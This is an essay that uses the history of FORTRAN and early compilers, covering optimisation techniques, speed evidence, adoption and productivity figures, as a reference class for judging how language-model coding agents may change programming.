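# What the history of compilers can and cannot tell us about automated programming

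## What did compilers automate?

A compiler is a program that translates a notation convenient for people into the numeric instructions that a computer's processor executes. In the early 1950s, almost everyone who used a computer wrote those instructions by hand, or in a shorthand very close to them. Compilers took over that work between 1952 and the 1970s, which many of the people doing it had not expected. John Backus, who led the IBM team that built the FORTRAN language and its compiler, recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) the common belief in 1954 that "efficient programming was something that could not be automated".

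Language models, which are neural networks trained on text and code, now write programs from requests in ordinary English. To estimate how this will change programming, forecasters need a reference class, a set of past cases that gives them a starting estimate, and compilers are the most obvious case. How similar compilers are to language models depends on exactly what compilers automated, which was less than the 1950s name for such systems, "automatic programming", suggests.

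### One formula on the IBM 704

FORTRAN first ran on the IBM 704, a large scientific computer. *Coding for the MIT-IBM 704 Computer* (Arden, Best and colleagues, 1957) explains that each of the machine's instructions filled one word of 36 binary digits. In most instructions, the first 18 digits gave the operation and the last 15 gave the memory address of the number to operate on. Such numeric instructions are called machine code. Assembly language replaces the operation digits with three letters and the address with a name, and one line usually stands for one machine instruction. Writing a program directly in either is called hand coding.

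A high-level language packs several machine instructions into one statement. FORTRAN did this for formulas, and COBOL did it a few years later for business records, in sentences modelled on English. In 1957 Backus, Beeber and colleagues, in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, took as their first example a root of the quadratic equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0:

```
ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A
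```

One asterisk means multiplication, two mean "to the power of", and SQRTF is a square-root routine from the library. A programmer coding by hand might have written the same calculation as follows, where the accumulator and the MQ are two registers, one-word stores inside the arithmetic unit.

```
LDQ  A         A into the MQ
FMP  C         A times C, into the accumulator
STO  T         save it at T
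CLA  B         B into the accumulator
FDP  TWO       B/2, into the MQ
STQ  H         save it at H
FMP  H         B/2 squared, into the accumulator
FSB  T         subtract A times C
TSX  SQRT,4    go to the square-root routine and return
FSB  H         subtract B/2
FDP  A         divide by A, result in the MQ
STQ  ROOT      save it at ROOT
```

The programmer also has to reserve words of memory for T, H and ROOT, and store the number 2 at TWO. Ordering the lines takes some skill. Squaring B/2 before multiplying A by C makes the program longer, because the programmer must store the square during the multiplication.

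With FORTRAN, the compiler did all of this. The programmer wrote the source program, here a single statement, and the compiler translated it into the object program, the machine code that ran. Backus and colleagues point out that the object program computes B/2 only once, though it appears twice in the statement. It also squares by multiplying instead of using the slower general routine for powers, which the programmer would have got by writing the exponent as 2.0 instead of 2. The compiler worked out the order of the steps from the parentheses and the usual precedence of the operators, and it assigned the storage. In programs with loops, it also allocated the 704's three index registers. The machine subtracts an index register's contents from an address, so that one instruction can work through a whole list of numbers.

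The programmer still had to do everything else, including knowing that this was the right formula, considering whether A might be zero or the quantity under the root negative, and writing the statements for those cases.

Programmers of the period had words for this division of labour. In *First Glossary of Programming Terminology*, a committee chaired by Grace Hopper defined coding as the list of operations that solve a given problem (Adams, Backus and colleagues, 1954). It defined programming much more broadly, as everything from asking a question to delivering the results, including numerical analysis and fitting the computer into an existing organisation. The committee therefore used "automatic coding" for techniques that bridge the gap between an easy description of the steps and an efficient final code, and "automatic programming" for techniques in which the computer also helps to plan.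 By these definitions FORTRAN automated coding, and its makers called it an automatic coding system in the title of their paper.

Compilers automated a narrow part of programming, but that part accounted for much of the labour. Backus and colleagues observed that, in many cases, making the general plan for solving a problem was a small job compared with devising and coding the machine procedures to carry it out.

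### Three kinds of "automatic programming"

Few people kept to the committee's distinction. In 1954 the phrase "automatic programming" covered assemblers, interpretive systems and compilers, and Backus recalled that to many programmers it meant only using letters for operations and names for addresses. This loose usage continued at least until 1960, when *Training Manual on Programming for the IBM 704* (Tibery, 1960) titled a chapter on assembly language "Automatic Programming" and introduced FORTRAN eight chapters later as an "automatic coding system".

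An assembler translates assembly language into machine code. The one that Arden and colleagues describe went over the program twice. On the first pass it counted instructions and noted which location each name stood for, and on the second it replaced names and letters with numbers. The programmer still chose every instruction but no longer had to do clerical work, such as renumbering addresses after inserting a line.

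Interpretive systems went further, because the machines were awkward to program. Most early computers had no index registers and no built-in floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers by storing each as a fraction and an exponent. Without floating-point arithmetic, programmers had to scale every quantity to fit the machine's registers. An interpretive system imitated an easier computer that had these features. The programmer wrote instructions for the imaginary machine, and the interpreter carried them out one at a time, using a subroutine (a ready-made piece of code for a frequent job) for each. John Mauchly's Short Code worked this way on the BINAC computer in 1949. Hopper (1978) explained in *Keynote Address* that Short Code never wrote out an actual program. An instruction inside a loop therefore had to be interpreted again on every repetition.

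A compiler translates a program once, before the calculation starts. The first program called a compiler was A-0, which Hopper wrote for the UNIVAC I between October 1951 and May 1952. Hopper's colleagues had been copying subroutines by hand from one program into another, and each time they had to add the new starting position to all the addresses. They turned out to be "lousy adders", and they also made copying mistakes, such as writing an A for a 4 or a 13 for a B. A-0 did both the copying and the adding. For each step, the programmer supplied the arguments, the results and a call word that identified a subroutine in the library. A-0 then fetched the subroutine and joined it to the previous one. The name "compiler" came from pulling things out of a library and putting them together. Hopper acknowledged that although A-0 was called a compiler, it "wasn't what you'd call one today". A present-day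 programmer would consider it closer to a linker, a program that joins finished pieces of machine code.

Who wrote the first compiler therefore depends on the definition. In *The Early Development of Programming Languages*, Knuth and Trabb Pardo (1976) credited Alick Glennie's AUTOCODE, a 1952 system for the Manchester Mark I. They passed over A-0, which was finished earlier, because the A-series languages were so primitive. Backus could not recognise Glennie's notation as algebra and preferred the system that Halcombe Laning and Niel Zierler built at MIT, which accepted formulas in nearly ordinary mathematical notation.

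All these early systems were slow. Backus put the slowdown at a factor of five or ten, and Laning and Zierler's translator was about ten times slower than an efficient hand-written program. That was a severe drawback for practical use at a time when, as Laning recalled in 1965, "machine time was king, and people-time was worthless" (quoted by Knuth and Trabb Pardo).

### What programming cost in 1954

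Backus wrote that programming and debugging accounted for up to three-quarters of the cost of running a computer centre. The centre's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer, and debugging, or looking for mistakes in programs, took between a quarter and a half of the computer's time.

If a computing centre spends $100, half on programmers and half on the machine, and half the machine's time goes on debugging, then programmers and debugging together cost $75. That leaves $25 for runs that produce answers. Even if debugging takes only a quarter of the machine's time, programmers and debugging still account for about 63 per cent of the spending. As computers got cheaper, the programmers' share of the bill could only grow, which was one of Backus's main reasons for proposing FORTRAN to his manager, Cuthbert Hurd, in late 1953.

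These figures are estimates based on average salaries, headcounts and rental prices, and the man who made them had a project to justify. They roughly agree with what Backus and colleagues had written in 1957, that preparing a problem for a large computer usually accounted for about two-thirds of what a scientist or engineer paid to have it solved. Laning's remark doesn't really contradict them, because he was not on the staff of MIT's Whirlwind computer. His working hours cost the machine's budget nothing, but his time on the machine was scarce.

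The same figures show why slow systems could not capture the saving. Even if automatic programming had made all programming and debugging free, the centre's $25 of productive runs would have cost $125 at a fivefold slowdown and $250 at a tenfold slowdown, compared with the original total of $100. No saving in labour could make up for that in work that ran week after week. For a problem that needed solving only once, the labour saved could outweigh the slower run, and Hopper recalled A-0 as a tool for such problems, usually run once for a quick answer.

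How much work a compiler could save also depended on the hardware. Knuth and Trabb Pardo report that Glennie, looking back in 1965, thought his compiler had been premature because, without floating-point hardware, programmers spent most of their effort scaling the calculation and comparatively little coding. The 704 had built-in floating-point arithmetic and index registers, which removed the main reason for interpretive systems. It also meant that slow arithmetic no longer masked inefficiency in compiled code. Backus's group concluded that FORTRAN would succeed only if its object programs ran almost as fast as hand-coded ones.

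### Language models and coding agents

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it. Given a prompt such as "solve these quadratic equations and report the ones with no real root", it can write the program in FORTRAN or any other common language, and a compiler or interpreter then processes that program as it would any other. The model works one level above the compiler, but no fixed rules connect the prompt with the program, so the same prompt can yield different code on different days. A coding agent is a language model set up to read a project's files, write and run code, and use the error messages to correct it, over many steps and sometimes for hours. Much of this work would have counted in 1954 as programming rather than coding, because it includes choosing the method.

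METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes the usual measure of agents' abilities in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It measures how long each task takes people, then finds the task length at which an agent has an even chance of success. The best agents now exceed 16 hours, above which estimates from this set of tasks are unreliable. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and could not establish an upper limit to its abilities, though the model still occasionally misread nuanced instructions. By November METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable results. The tasks behind the time horizons are also self-contained and well specified, and a program can check the outcome. Agents have a weaker record on work that requires judging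 what is worth doing. METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a test of six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None of them met the standard the group sets for its employees.

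The comparison between compilers and language models depends on output, jobs and trust. Output here means how many hours of work each saved, and on which parts of the task. The effect on jobs depends on buyers as well as programmers, through the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If it is above one for software, total spending on programming grows even as each program gets cheaper, and if it is below one, spending shrinks. Trust is about whether anyone still needs to read the generated code. A programmer who stops reading object programs risks missing miscompilations, where the compiler turns a correct source program into a wrong object program. Catching such an error requires a specification, a statement of what the program must do, to check its behaviour against. The source program largely serves this purpose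 for a compiler, but an English request to a language model seldom can.

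## Could a compiler match hand-written code?

The programs FORTRAN produced had to run almost as fast as hand-coded ones, and in 1954 hardly anyone outside John Backus's group at IBM thought this possible. That winter Backus and two colleagues, Harlan Herrick and Irving Ziller, described their plans to five or six groups of customers who had ordered the new 704 computer. Backus recalled that the audiences were mostly sceptical, especially of the claim about efficiency, and offered almost no suggestions.

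### The sceptics' case

The sceptics' doubts came from experience. The automatic programming systems they knew were slow, and many had been sold with extravagant promises. Backus (1976), in *Programming in America in the 1950s*, likened some of the promoters to sellers of snake oil. Their talks suggested that a system could almost understand its users, but a closer look was likely to reveal a program for clerical chores, full of exceptions. Backus had himself written one of the slow systems, an interpreter for the IBM 701 called Speedcoding.

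Backus had little more evidence for his new claims. In a November 1954 report, his group predicted that FORTRAN programs would run in about the same time as hand-coded ones. Backus later said this prediction rested more on faith than on knowledge. The group also predicted that FORTRAN would virtually eliminate coding and debugging. It told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months, but the work took more than two years.

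The 704 made the task harder. Suppose that on an older machine a floating-point subroutine takes 100 units of time. The housekeeping around it, such as computing addresses and testing for the end of a loop, takes 10 units in hand-written code and 40 in clumsy compiled code. The compiled program needs 140 units against 110, so it is 27 per cent slower. The 704's built-in arithmetic was about ten times faster, which cuts the 100 units to 10. With the same housekeeping, the compiled program now needs 50 units against 20, or two and a half times as long. The compiler is no worse, but its inefficiencies have, in Backus's words, "nowhere to hide". The 704's index registers widened the gap further, because a good programmer could use them to make the housekeeping very fast.

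A deeper objection was that a compiler works by fixed rules, so somebody would have to find rules that did as well as the experts' unwritten tricks on nearly every program. Backus remembered programming in the early 1950s as a "black art", with almost no general principles. Each programmer had private tricks, and other people could not read the resulting programs well enough to reuse them.

Pride also contributed to the scepticism. Backus wrote of a "priesthood" of programmers who disliked the idea of opening their craft to outsiders, though he called his own impressions biased. At a conference on the history of programming languages, he conceded that the scepticism "was not really unreasonable" (Backus 1978, *Transcript of Presentation*).

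His group accepted much of it. They believed that customers might well reject FORTRAN if, in its first months, it turned any reasonable scientific program into an object program only half as fast as a hand-coded one. An average computing centre could have afforded half speed. For the centre with the $100 bill, productive runs would cost $50 instead of $25, but a compiler could make up the difference by cutting a third of the $75 spent on programming and debugging. But the main customers for the 704 were aerospace companies, which ran very large calculations, so machine time mattered more to them. The group therefore treated language design as the easy part and put most of its effort into the compiler.

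### How the compiler worked

The compiler had six sections. One to three people wrote each section and agreed with those writing neighbouring sections on what would pass between them. The instruction counts below are approximations that Backus and colleagues published in 1957.

| Section | Task | Main authors | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the source program and translate formulas | Herrick, Nutt, Sheridan | 5,500 |
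| 2 | Translate loops and array references | Nelson, Ziller | 6,000 |
| 3 | Merge the results into one program | Goldberg | 2,500 |
| 4 | Estimate how often each part will run | Haibt | 3,000 |
| 5 | Make do with three index registers | Best | 5,000 |
| 6 | Assemble the object program | Nutt | 2,000 |

Section 1 read the source program once. It translated the arithmetic and filed in tables whatever it could not yet translate. In the formula A + B\*\*C\*(E + F), a person sees that the power and the sum in parentheses come first, then the multiplication, then the addition of A. The compiler worked this out symbol by symbol, giving each operation a level number according to a set of rules. Its first scan of this formula defined ten intermediate quantities, some of them pointless, such as one that stood for F alone. It then deleted the pointless ones, which left four, here in the order of calculation:

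```
u5 = E + F
u4 = B ** C
u3 = u4 * u5
u0 = A + u3
```

The multiplication leaves u3 in the accumulator, where the addition uses it, so the compiler left out the instructions that would have stored u3 in memory and fetched it back. It also reordered operations of equal rank when this reduced memory accesses.

Loops were harder. A FORTRAN programmer writes a loop with a DO statement, which repeats the lines below it, down to a numbered line, for successive values of a variable. These lines add up a table of 20 rows and 20 columns, where A(I,J) is the number in row I and column J:

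```
      SUM = 0.0
      DO 5 J = 1, 20
      DO 5 I = 1, 20
    5 SUM = SUM + A(I,J)
```

FORTRAN stored tables column by column, so A(I,J) lies 20 × (J − 1) + (I − 1) places from the start of the table. A literal translation would evaluate that expression, including the multiplication, on each of the 400 repetitions. Someone coding by hand would see that each number lies next to the previous one and move the address by one place. If the loops ran along the rows instead, the step would be 20 places.

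Robert Nelson and Irving Ziller, who wrote section 2, found general rules for doing the same. If DO statements controlled the subscripts, the address changed by a constant amount on each iteration, so the compiler produced code that added the constant. It moved calculations from inner loops to outer ones or did them during compilation. When a nest of loops went through a whole table in storage order, as this one does, the compiler could replace the two-dimensional indexing with a single pass through consecutive words.

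The number of cases to handle grew alarmingly. *FORTRAN*, a 1964 paper by Backus and Heising, gives the example of a loop that refers to A(I,J) and also contains the statement J = J + F(K). To know whether it could update the address by simple additions, the compiler would have to trace every change to K in the loop and look up the definition of F. The group restricted the language instead. Subscripts had to be simple linear expressions, a table could have at most three subscripts, and the variable of a DO statement could change only by a constant positive step. Programmers could still build loops out of IF and GO TO statements, but the compiler then recalculated addresses from scratch. FORTRAN competed with hand coding partly because its makers had narrowed the problem, and partly because programmers could tell from the DO statement which loops would run fast.

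Nelson and Ziller had also planned to assign values to the 704's three index registers, but found that they could not do it well at the same time as everything else. Backus suggested that they write code for an imaginary 704 with unlimited index registers and leave converting it for the real machine to later sections of the compiler. Section 3 merged the formulas and the loops into one complete program for this imaginary machine.

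To convert the program, the compiler needed to know which parts would run most often. Section 4 of the compiler, which Lois Haibt wrote, divided the program into basic blocks, stretches of code with one entry and one exit. It then simulated many runs of the program, choosing at random at each branch, and counted how often control passed from one block to another. Programmers could make these counts more accurate by estimating the odds of each branch in a FREQUENCY statement.

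Section 5, by Sheldon Best, began with the busiest link between two blocks and extended it forwards and backwards along the busiest paths. Within this region it simulated the three real registers. When an instruction needed a value that none of them held, the compiler looked ahead to find which register it could best free, and loaded the value there. It saved the old value only if that value had changed. Then it repeated the process from the busiest remaining link, until one region covered the whole program. Because the busiest code came first, most of the loading and saving ended up in code that seldom ran. For code without branches, Best's rule for choosing a register was the one Belady proved optimal about ten years later. Section 6 turned the result into binary machine code and added the library routines.

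Sections 2, 4 and 5, which dealt mainly with loops and index registers, account for 14,000 of the 24,000 instructions in the table. Translating formulas, the feature that gave FORTRAN its name, was the smaller job. The whole compiler took about 18 staff-years. Alan Perlis, whose group wrote a simpler algebraic compiler called IT for the smaller IBM 650, used to ask in talks why FORTRAN had taken 25 staff-years when one of his graduate students had written IT in a summer. Backus answered that IT did not try to optimise its object programs. Most of the difference between a summer and 18 staff-years came from the optimisation needed to answer the sceptics.

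### Output that surprised its authors

When the first compiled fragments appeared in 1956, the group often thought the compiler had made a mistake. Backus described how they would study a program carefully before realising it was correct. The compiler might rearrange a long stretch of calculation to save a single instruction. It also produced jumps that matched no statement in the source program, and the same DO statement could produce no instructions in one program and several scattered groups of instructions in another.

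FORTRAN's output could surprise the people who built the compiler because it seldom translated a statement in isolation. Earlier systems had mostly filled in the blanks in ready-made instruction sequences, but Backus and colleagues reported that FORTRAN's output rarely contained even three instructions in a row that could have come from such a template. Each instruction depended on its surroundings, and sometimes on the structure of the whole program. Peter Sheridan could explain how an expression had changed beyond recognition, and Nelson or Ziller could work out the indexing. But each knew only one section of the compiler, and the surprises came from all the sections acting on the same program.

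Customers reacted similarly. Allen (1982) writes in *A Technological Review of the FORTRAN I Compiler* that the compiler sometimes produced code so good "that users thought it was wrong". George Ryckman, who supervised computer operations at General Motors Research, recalled at the 1978 conference that it was great sport to read the object programs and either marvel at the compiler or question its sanity (*Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*).

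### How fast were the programs?

The evidence on speed is thinner than FORTRAN's reputation suggests. In 1957 Backus and colleagues described one job whose programmer thought hand coding would not have made it appreciably faster. A year later Backus wrote in *Automatic Programming* that users had found FORTRAN programs about as fast as hand-coded ones, and that the two were about equally long. In 1964 Backus and Heising said that the compiled programs usually compared well with hand-coded ones, provided the programmer used DO statements and did not write wasteful source code. By 1976 Backus said that they were often better than hand-coded programs.

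All these statements come from IBM, and the claim grew stronger over the years. None of them includes running times for the same job coded by hand and compiled. Allen, who praised the compiler most highly, also worked for IBM. In *The Fortran I Compiler*, Padua (2000) of the University of Illinois called it the first demonstration that a program could generate efficient machine code from a high-level language, but he was describing its techniques four decades later. Ryckman, a customer, had named running time as one of the big unknowns before the compiler arrived. His account gives figures for programming effort and total cost but doesn't compare running times. Nobody outside IBM seems to have published such a comparison for the 704.

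Outside evidence on later compilers suggests that an expert could still beat the compiler on small pieces of code. In an internet discussion titled *FTN Compiler*, a programmer who had worked on the CDC 6600, a supercomputer of the 1960s, recalled consistently beating its FORTRAN compiler by writing inner loops in assembly language. The same programmer doubted that anyone could beat it over a large program, because nobody would have time to tune all of it by hand. In tests reported in *Unrolling Loops in FORTRAN* (1979), a routine that adds a multiple of one list of numbers to another ran 27 per cent faster on an IBM 370/195 when the programmer wrote out the body of the loop four times, which reduced the time spent on counting and jumping. IBM's FORTRAN H, one of the best optimising compilers of its day, had not made that improvement itself.

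FORTRAN I therefore probably came close to ordinary hand coding on the loops it was designed for, and a patient expert could probably beat it on the few lines that mattered most. Over a long program, the compiler had the advantage because a human coder would tire. The 1954 report had already said that FORTRAN could apply lengthy techniques that a human coder would have "neither the time nor inclination" to use.

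The compiler itself was slow. Backus and Heising reported that it needed about a minute to translate a program with the single word STOP, and after that produced about 100 instructions a minute. One of the first large programs took 20 minutes to compile. The compiler spent 10 of those minutes planning the use of index registers, although the program did not use any. For short programs that ran only once, compiling could account for much of the total machine time.

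### Adoption

IBM sent the compiler to every 704 installation in April 1957, and the group spent the summer correcting its many errors. By the end of that year, FORTRAN accounted for 40 per cent of the load on General Motors Research's 704. Some of this was existing work the staff had converted from assembly language, but Ryckman said a more significant part came from groups other than the laboratory's own programmers.

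An April 1958 survey of 26 IBM 704 installations found that over half used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems. Many used it for 80 per cent or more, and almost all used it for something. By that autumn about 60 installations, with 66 machines in total, had the compiler, and Backus reported that FORTRAN was probably producing more than half of their machine instructions. That figure is an estimate of instructions produced, not running time, so a large program hand-coded in 1956 could still run every night without adding to the count.

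These figures also come from IBM, but Ryckman's testimony supports them. So does the decision by SHARE, the 704 users' own organisation, to make FORTRAN its second official language for exchanging programs, after assembly language. Some programmers held out. J. A. N. Lee, who chaired the 1978 session, admitted that in 1959 he was still "steadfastly resisting" algebraic languages.

Rapid adoption shows that any remaining loss of speed mattered less to most customers than the savings in labour. It does not prove that compiled programs were as fast as hand-coded ones, because a slower program could still be cheaper overall. In the *Transcript of Question and Answer Section* from the same session, Aaron Finerman, who had been a sceptical manager at the time, asked Backus why people had accepted FORTRAN so quickly. Backus thought there were many reasons, but that the main one was economics. He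 said it was a proposition you couldn't refuse unless you had special problems that FORTRAN did not handle well.

### Where hand coding survived

People with special problems went on writing assembly language for decades, often inside FORTRAN programs. The first version of FORTRAN made this difficult, because programmers had to write an application entirely in FORTRAN or not use FORTRAN at all. They also had to recompile the whole program after every correction, which according to Ryckman typically made programs of more than 300 or 400 statements too expensive. FORTRAN II, which IBM released in the spring of 1958, let programmers compile the parts of a program separately and write some of them in assembly language. Ryckman credited FORTRAN II with establishing FORTRAN for nearly all application programming at General Motors Research.

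Coding the critical portions of a routine in assembly language became the usual compromise. In a passage that the cryptographer Bernstein quotes, Donald Knuth wrote in 1974 that this was still the standard procedure and that he hoped it would die out.

Business data processing was slower to adopt compilers than scientific computing. Backus wrote in 1958 that efficiency mattered much more in business data processing and was harder to achieve. Operating systems, the programs that manage a computer and share it among its users, were written in assembly language for even longer. They need direct control of the hardware, they always take up memory, and any inefficiency in them slows every other program. IBM wrote its large OS/360 system in assembly language in the mid-1960s. Burroughs, a competitor, was already using a high-level language for its operating system, but few companies followed until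 the 1970s. The best-known change came in the summer of 1973, when Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie at Bell Labs rewrote the Unix operating system in C, a high-level language that gives the programmer close control of memory. The new version was about a third larger, which they accepted because it was much easier to understand and modify, and it also did more. C later made it possible to move Unix to other kinds of computer without rewriting it from scratch.

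Small machines were short of memory, and each new generation of them brought the problem back. By late 1958, about 265 IBM 650 installations had asked for a version of FORTRAN, though Backus did not know how much they used it. Twenty-five years later, Lotus released its 1-2-3 spreadsheet for the IBM PC, written in assembly language to make it small and fast. Lotus did not move it to C until Release 3 in 1989, and sold an assembly-language version alongside that release for computers with less memory.

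Better compilers helped end hand coding, but progress was not steady. Backus thought no compiler matched FORTRAN I's treatment of loops until the middle or late 1960s, when the research of Frances Allen and John Cocke at IBM began to produce results. In 1975 Cocke's group started work on the 801, a computer with simple instructions and many registers, designed together with its compiler. Many processors of the 1980s took the same approach, which suited compilers better than human programmers.

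Cheaper hardware mattered at least as much, because it changed what programmers wanted. IBM's *1130 FORTRAN Programming Techniques*, a manual for a small computer of the 1960s, says that good programmers from 1954 to 1959 coded and recoded a program to make it as small or as fast as possible. With FORTRAN they often had a working program after one or two compilations, and their main concern became getting usable results. Some users stopped wanting the optimisation that Backus's group had worked so hard on. On a forum about compilers, a programmer who signed as Bob recalled that FORTRAN H took over half an hour to compile a program of about 3,000 lines with full optimisation. The forum's moderator described a compiler whose makers added a switch to skip most of the optimisation. They were surprised to find that everybody used it all the time, because most compilations were for debugging, not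 production runs.

By the 1990s few programmers wrote whole applications in assembly language. Programmers still use it in the start-up code of operating systems and in the inner loops of cryptographic and video software, where a few lines run so often that hand coding is still worth the effort.

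## How much work did compilers save?

FORTRAN's object programs only had to match hand-coded ones, because FORTRAN was meant to save labour. Backus and colleagues expected it to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been. The figures early users reported range from 2½:1 to 21:1, largely because they measure different things.

| Where | What fell | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
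| One job, 1957 | Lines written, compared with machine instructions produced | 21 to 1 |
| The same job | Hours of coding, compared with the programmer's guess for hand coding | About 6 to 1 |
| Average program, 1958 | Lines written, compared with machine instructions produced | 7 to 1 |
| Service Bureau Corporation | Cost of programming and debugging, per machine instruction | 4 to 1 |
| General Motors Research | Programming effort, leaving out problem analysis | 5 or 10 to 1 |
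| General Motors Research | Cost of a programming assignment, including computer time | 2½ to 1 |

### Lines and hours

In the 1957 job, a programmer took a one-day course in FORTRAN, consulted the manual, and wrote the program in four hours as 47 statements. The 704 took six minutes to turn them into about 1,000 instructions. The first results were wrong, but the programmer found the mistake by studying them, rewrote one statement, and compiled a correct program. Backus and colleagues warned that a single case is seldom a good measure of a system, particularly when the system's authors choose it.

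A year later Backus gave the average as seven instructions per statement, not counting library subroutines. The 1957 count may have included them, which would explain part of the gap. The ratio also depends on the program. The quadratic formula took twelve instructions by hand, but a GO TO statement needs only one. For a program that proved geometry theorems, Backus expected about 16,000 instructions from 3,000 to 4,800 statements, or roughly three to five per statement.

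FORTRAN reduced the time needed by less than the 21-to-1 reduction in lines, because each FORTRAN statement needs more thought than a machine instruction. The programmer in the 1957 job guessed that hand coding would have taken three days. If those were eight-hour days, that is about 42 instructions an hour, compared with 12 FORTRAN statements an hour, so the saving in hours was about 6 to 1. Including the day's training, the saving on this first program was only 2 to 1. But the guess left out debugging, which would probably have taken longer by hand.

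### Costs

Most 704 installations had no accurate figures for what programming cost them, but the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract, kept accurate records of staff time and the machine time used in debugging. These covered many jobs in assembly language and many others in FORTRAN. Backus reported that a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much when it came from a FORTRAN program.

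Cost per instruction can be misleading, because a compiler that added useless instructions would make programming look cheaper. That is a minor worry here, since according to Backus, FORTRAN programs were about as long as hand-coded ones. But the company was comparing different jobs, and if it used FORTRAN for the easier ones, the true saving was smaller.

The customer also had to pay for the runs that produced answers. Backus put programming and debugging in assembly language at between half and three-quarters of the total cost of solving a problem. If that part falls to a quarter and the production runs cost the same as before, the new total, as a fraction of the old one, is:

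```
Programming was 3/4:  0.25 + 0.75 x 0.25 = 0.4375   (2.3 times cheaper)
Programming was 1/2:  0.50 + 0.50 x 0.25 = 0.625    (1.6 times cheaper)
```

Even if programming had cost nothing, the whole job would still have cost a quarter as much as before in one case and half as much in the other. The calculation also assumes that compiled programs ran as fast as hand-coded ones. If they had run at half the speed, the first customer would have paid 69 per cent of the old bill, but the second would have paid 112.5 per cent.

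At General Motors Research, Ryckman reported that programming and coding took a fifth to a tenth of the effort they had taken in assembly language, not counting time spent formulating and analysing the problem. The combined cost of people and computer time for programming, compiling, recompiling and debugging fell by less, at 2½ to 1 over a large set of programs. The two results are compatible. If coding labour had made up three-quarters of the original cost and fell to a fifth of its former level, with nothing else changing, the total would fall to 40 per cent, or 2½ to 1. If labour fell to a tenth, its original share would have to be two-thirds.

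The General Motors ratio is best compared with the Service Bureau Corporation's 4 to 1, because both cover staff and machine time up to a working program. On that basis the two organisations' results differ considerably. The General Motors ratio is close to the 2.3 calculated above, but this is partly a coincidence, because the 2.3 includes production runs, while Ryckman's list of costs ends with debugging.

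Elapsed time could fall further than cost. Backus and colleagues had written that planning, writing and debugging took more than 90 per cent of the time between starting on a problem and solving it. In 1958 Backus said that FORTRAN often cut elapsed programming time to a tenth. An engineer waiting for an answer may well have cared more about the time saved than about the cost.

### Programs grew

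Ryckman said the savings "had less meaning" in practice, because programs became larger and more complex and direct comparison was no longer possible. He estimated that the laboratory's computer workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have if only its own programming group had written programs, and had done so in assembly language.

Some of the new programs could not realistically have been written in machine code. People working on programs to prove geometry theorems and play chess told Backus that the task would be virtually impossible if they also had to deal with machine code. A cost ratio for jobs people were already doing leaves out the value of such programs.

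Valuing every new program at what it would have cost to code by hand would also overstate the benefit. If a laboratory had thought a program worth that much, and could find the programmers, it would probably have paid for it before FORTRAN. Many of the additional programs were therefore worth less than they would have cost to code by hand, even if they were worth much more than they cost in FORTRAN, so a tripled workload doesn't mean the benefit tripled.

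### Later comparisons with assembly language

By the mid-1960s, programmers had finished enough projects in both high-level and low-level languages for a statistical comparison. The System Development Corporation, a software contractor for the US Air Force, collected questionnaires on 169 projects from its own staff, seven other companies and 14 Air Force organisations. In *Current Results from the Analysis of Cost Data for Computer Programming*, Fleishman (1966) compared the 46 projects in high-level languages with the 123 in assembly or machine language. The averages were as follows.

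| | Assembly or machine language | High-level language |
|---|---|---|
| Machine instructions per person-month | 610 | 1,977 |
| Source lines per person-month | 511 | 389 |
| Computer hours per 1,000 machine instructions | 30 | 10 |
| Months from start to finish | 9.6 | 8.2 |

Programmers using high-level languages produced 3.2 times as many machine instructions per month and used a third as much computer time per instruction. That productivity gain is well below the 10 to 1 that Backus had heard from some FORTRAN users. Their projects took fewer than half as many person-months on average, but almost as many calendar months.

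Output varied widely within each group, from 10 to 7,250 machine instructions per person-month in the assembly group and from 105 to 13,889 in the other. Fleishman doubted that the sample was representative and suspected that respondents had understood some questions differently. The two groups also contained different kinds of work. Business programs averaged 1,521 machine instructions per person-month, while utility programs, such as compilers, averaged 410. Fleishman suggested that this gap might partly reflect business programmers' heavier use of high-level languages. It is just as plausible that high-level languages looked more productive because people used them for business programs, which were easier to write.

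Nelson (1966) included the same data in a guide for managers, *Management Handbook for the Estimation of Computer Programming Costs*, and added that object programs compiled from COBOL, or from the military language JOVIAL, were 10 to 15 per cent larger than hand-coded versions. Adjusting Fleishman's ratio by 15 per cent reduces it from 3.2 to about 2.8. The handbook also reprinted, without comment, claims from the trade literature that new techniques had cut the cost of preparing a program from $8 an instruction to 80 cents, and that coding accounted for less than 5 per cent of a computer centre's costs. If coding was such a small share, even a tenfold saving on it would have cut the centre's costs by less than 5 per cent.

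In *Some Recent Contributions to Computer Programming Management*, Nelson (1968) called the advantage of high-level languages per machine instruction statistically significant, but warned managers not to treat the project's cost equations as evidence of cause and effect. A significance test can show that two groups of projects differ by more than chance would explain, but not that the language caused the difference.

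A threefold saving might arise because a program takes fewer lines in a high-level language than in assembly language. The programmers of Multics, a time-sharing operating system that MIT, Bell Laboratories and General Electric built in the 1960s, worked mostly in PL/I, a high-level language. Corbató, one of the system's designers, reported in *PL/I As a Tool for System Programming* (1969) that programmers produced about the same number of debugged lines per day in a high-level language as in assembly language. The monthly averages of 511 and 389 source lines in the Air Force study roughly fit this rule. The 1957 FORTRAN job does not, but its programmer's estimate for hand coding left out debugging.

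If the rule is right, the saving depends on how many hand-written instructions each statement replaces. The Multics compiler produced about ten machine instructions per statement, but Corbató judged the compiled code about half as good as hand-written code. On a first attempt, good programmers often got code five to ten times worse than hand-written code, because they did not realise how much machinery some statements invoked. Counting all ten instructions as work saved would therefore overstate the saving, since hand-written code would have needed fewer.

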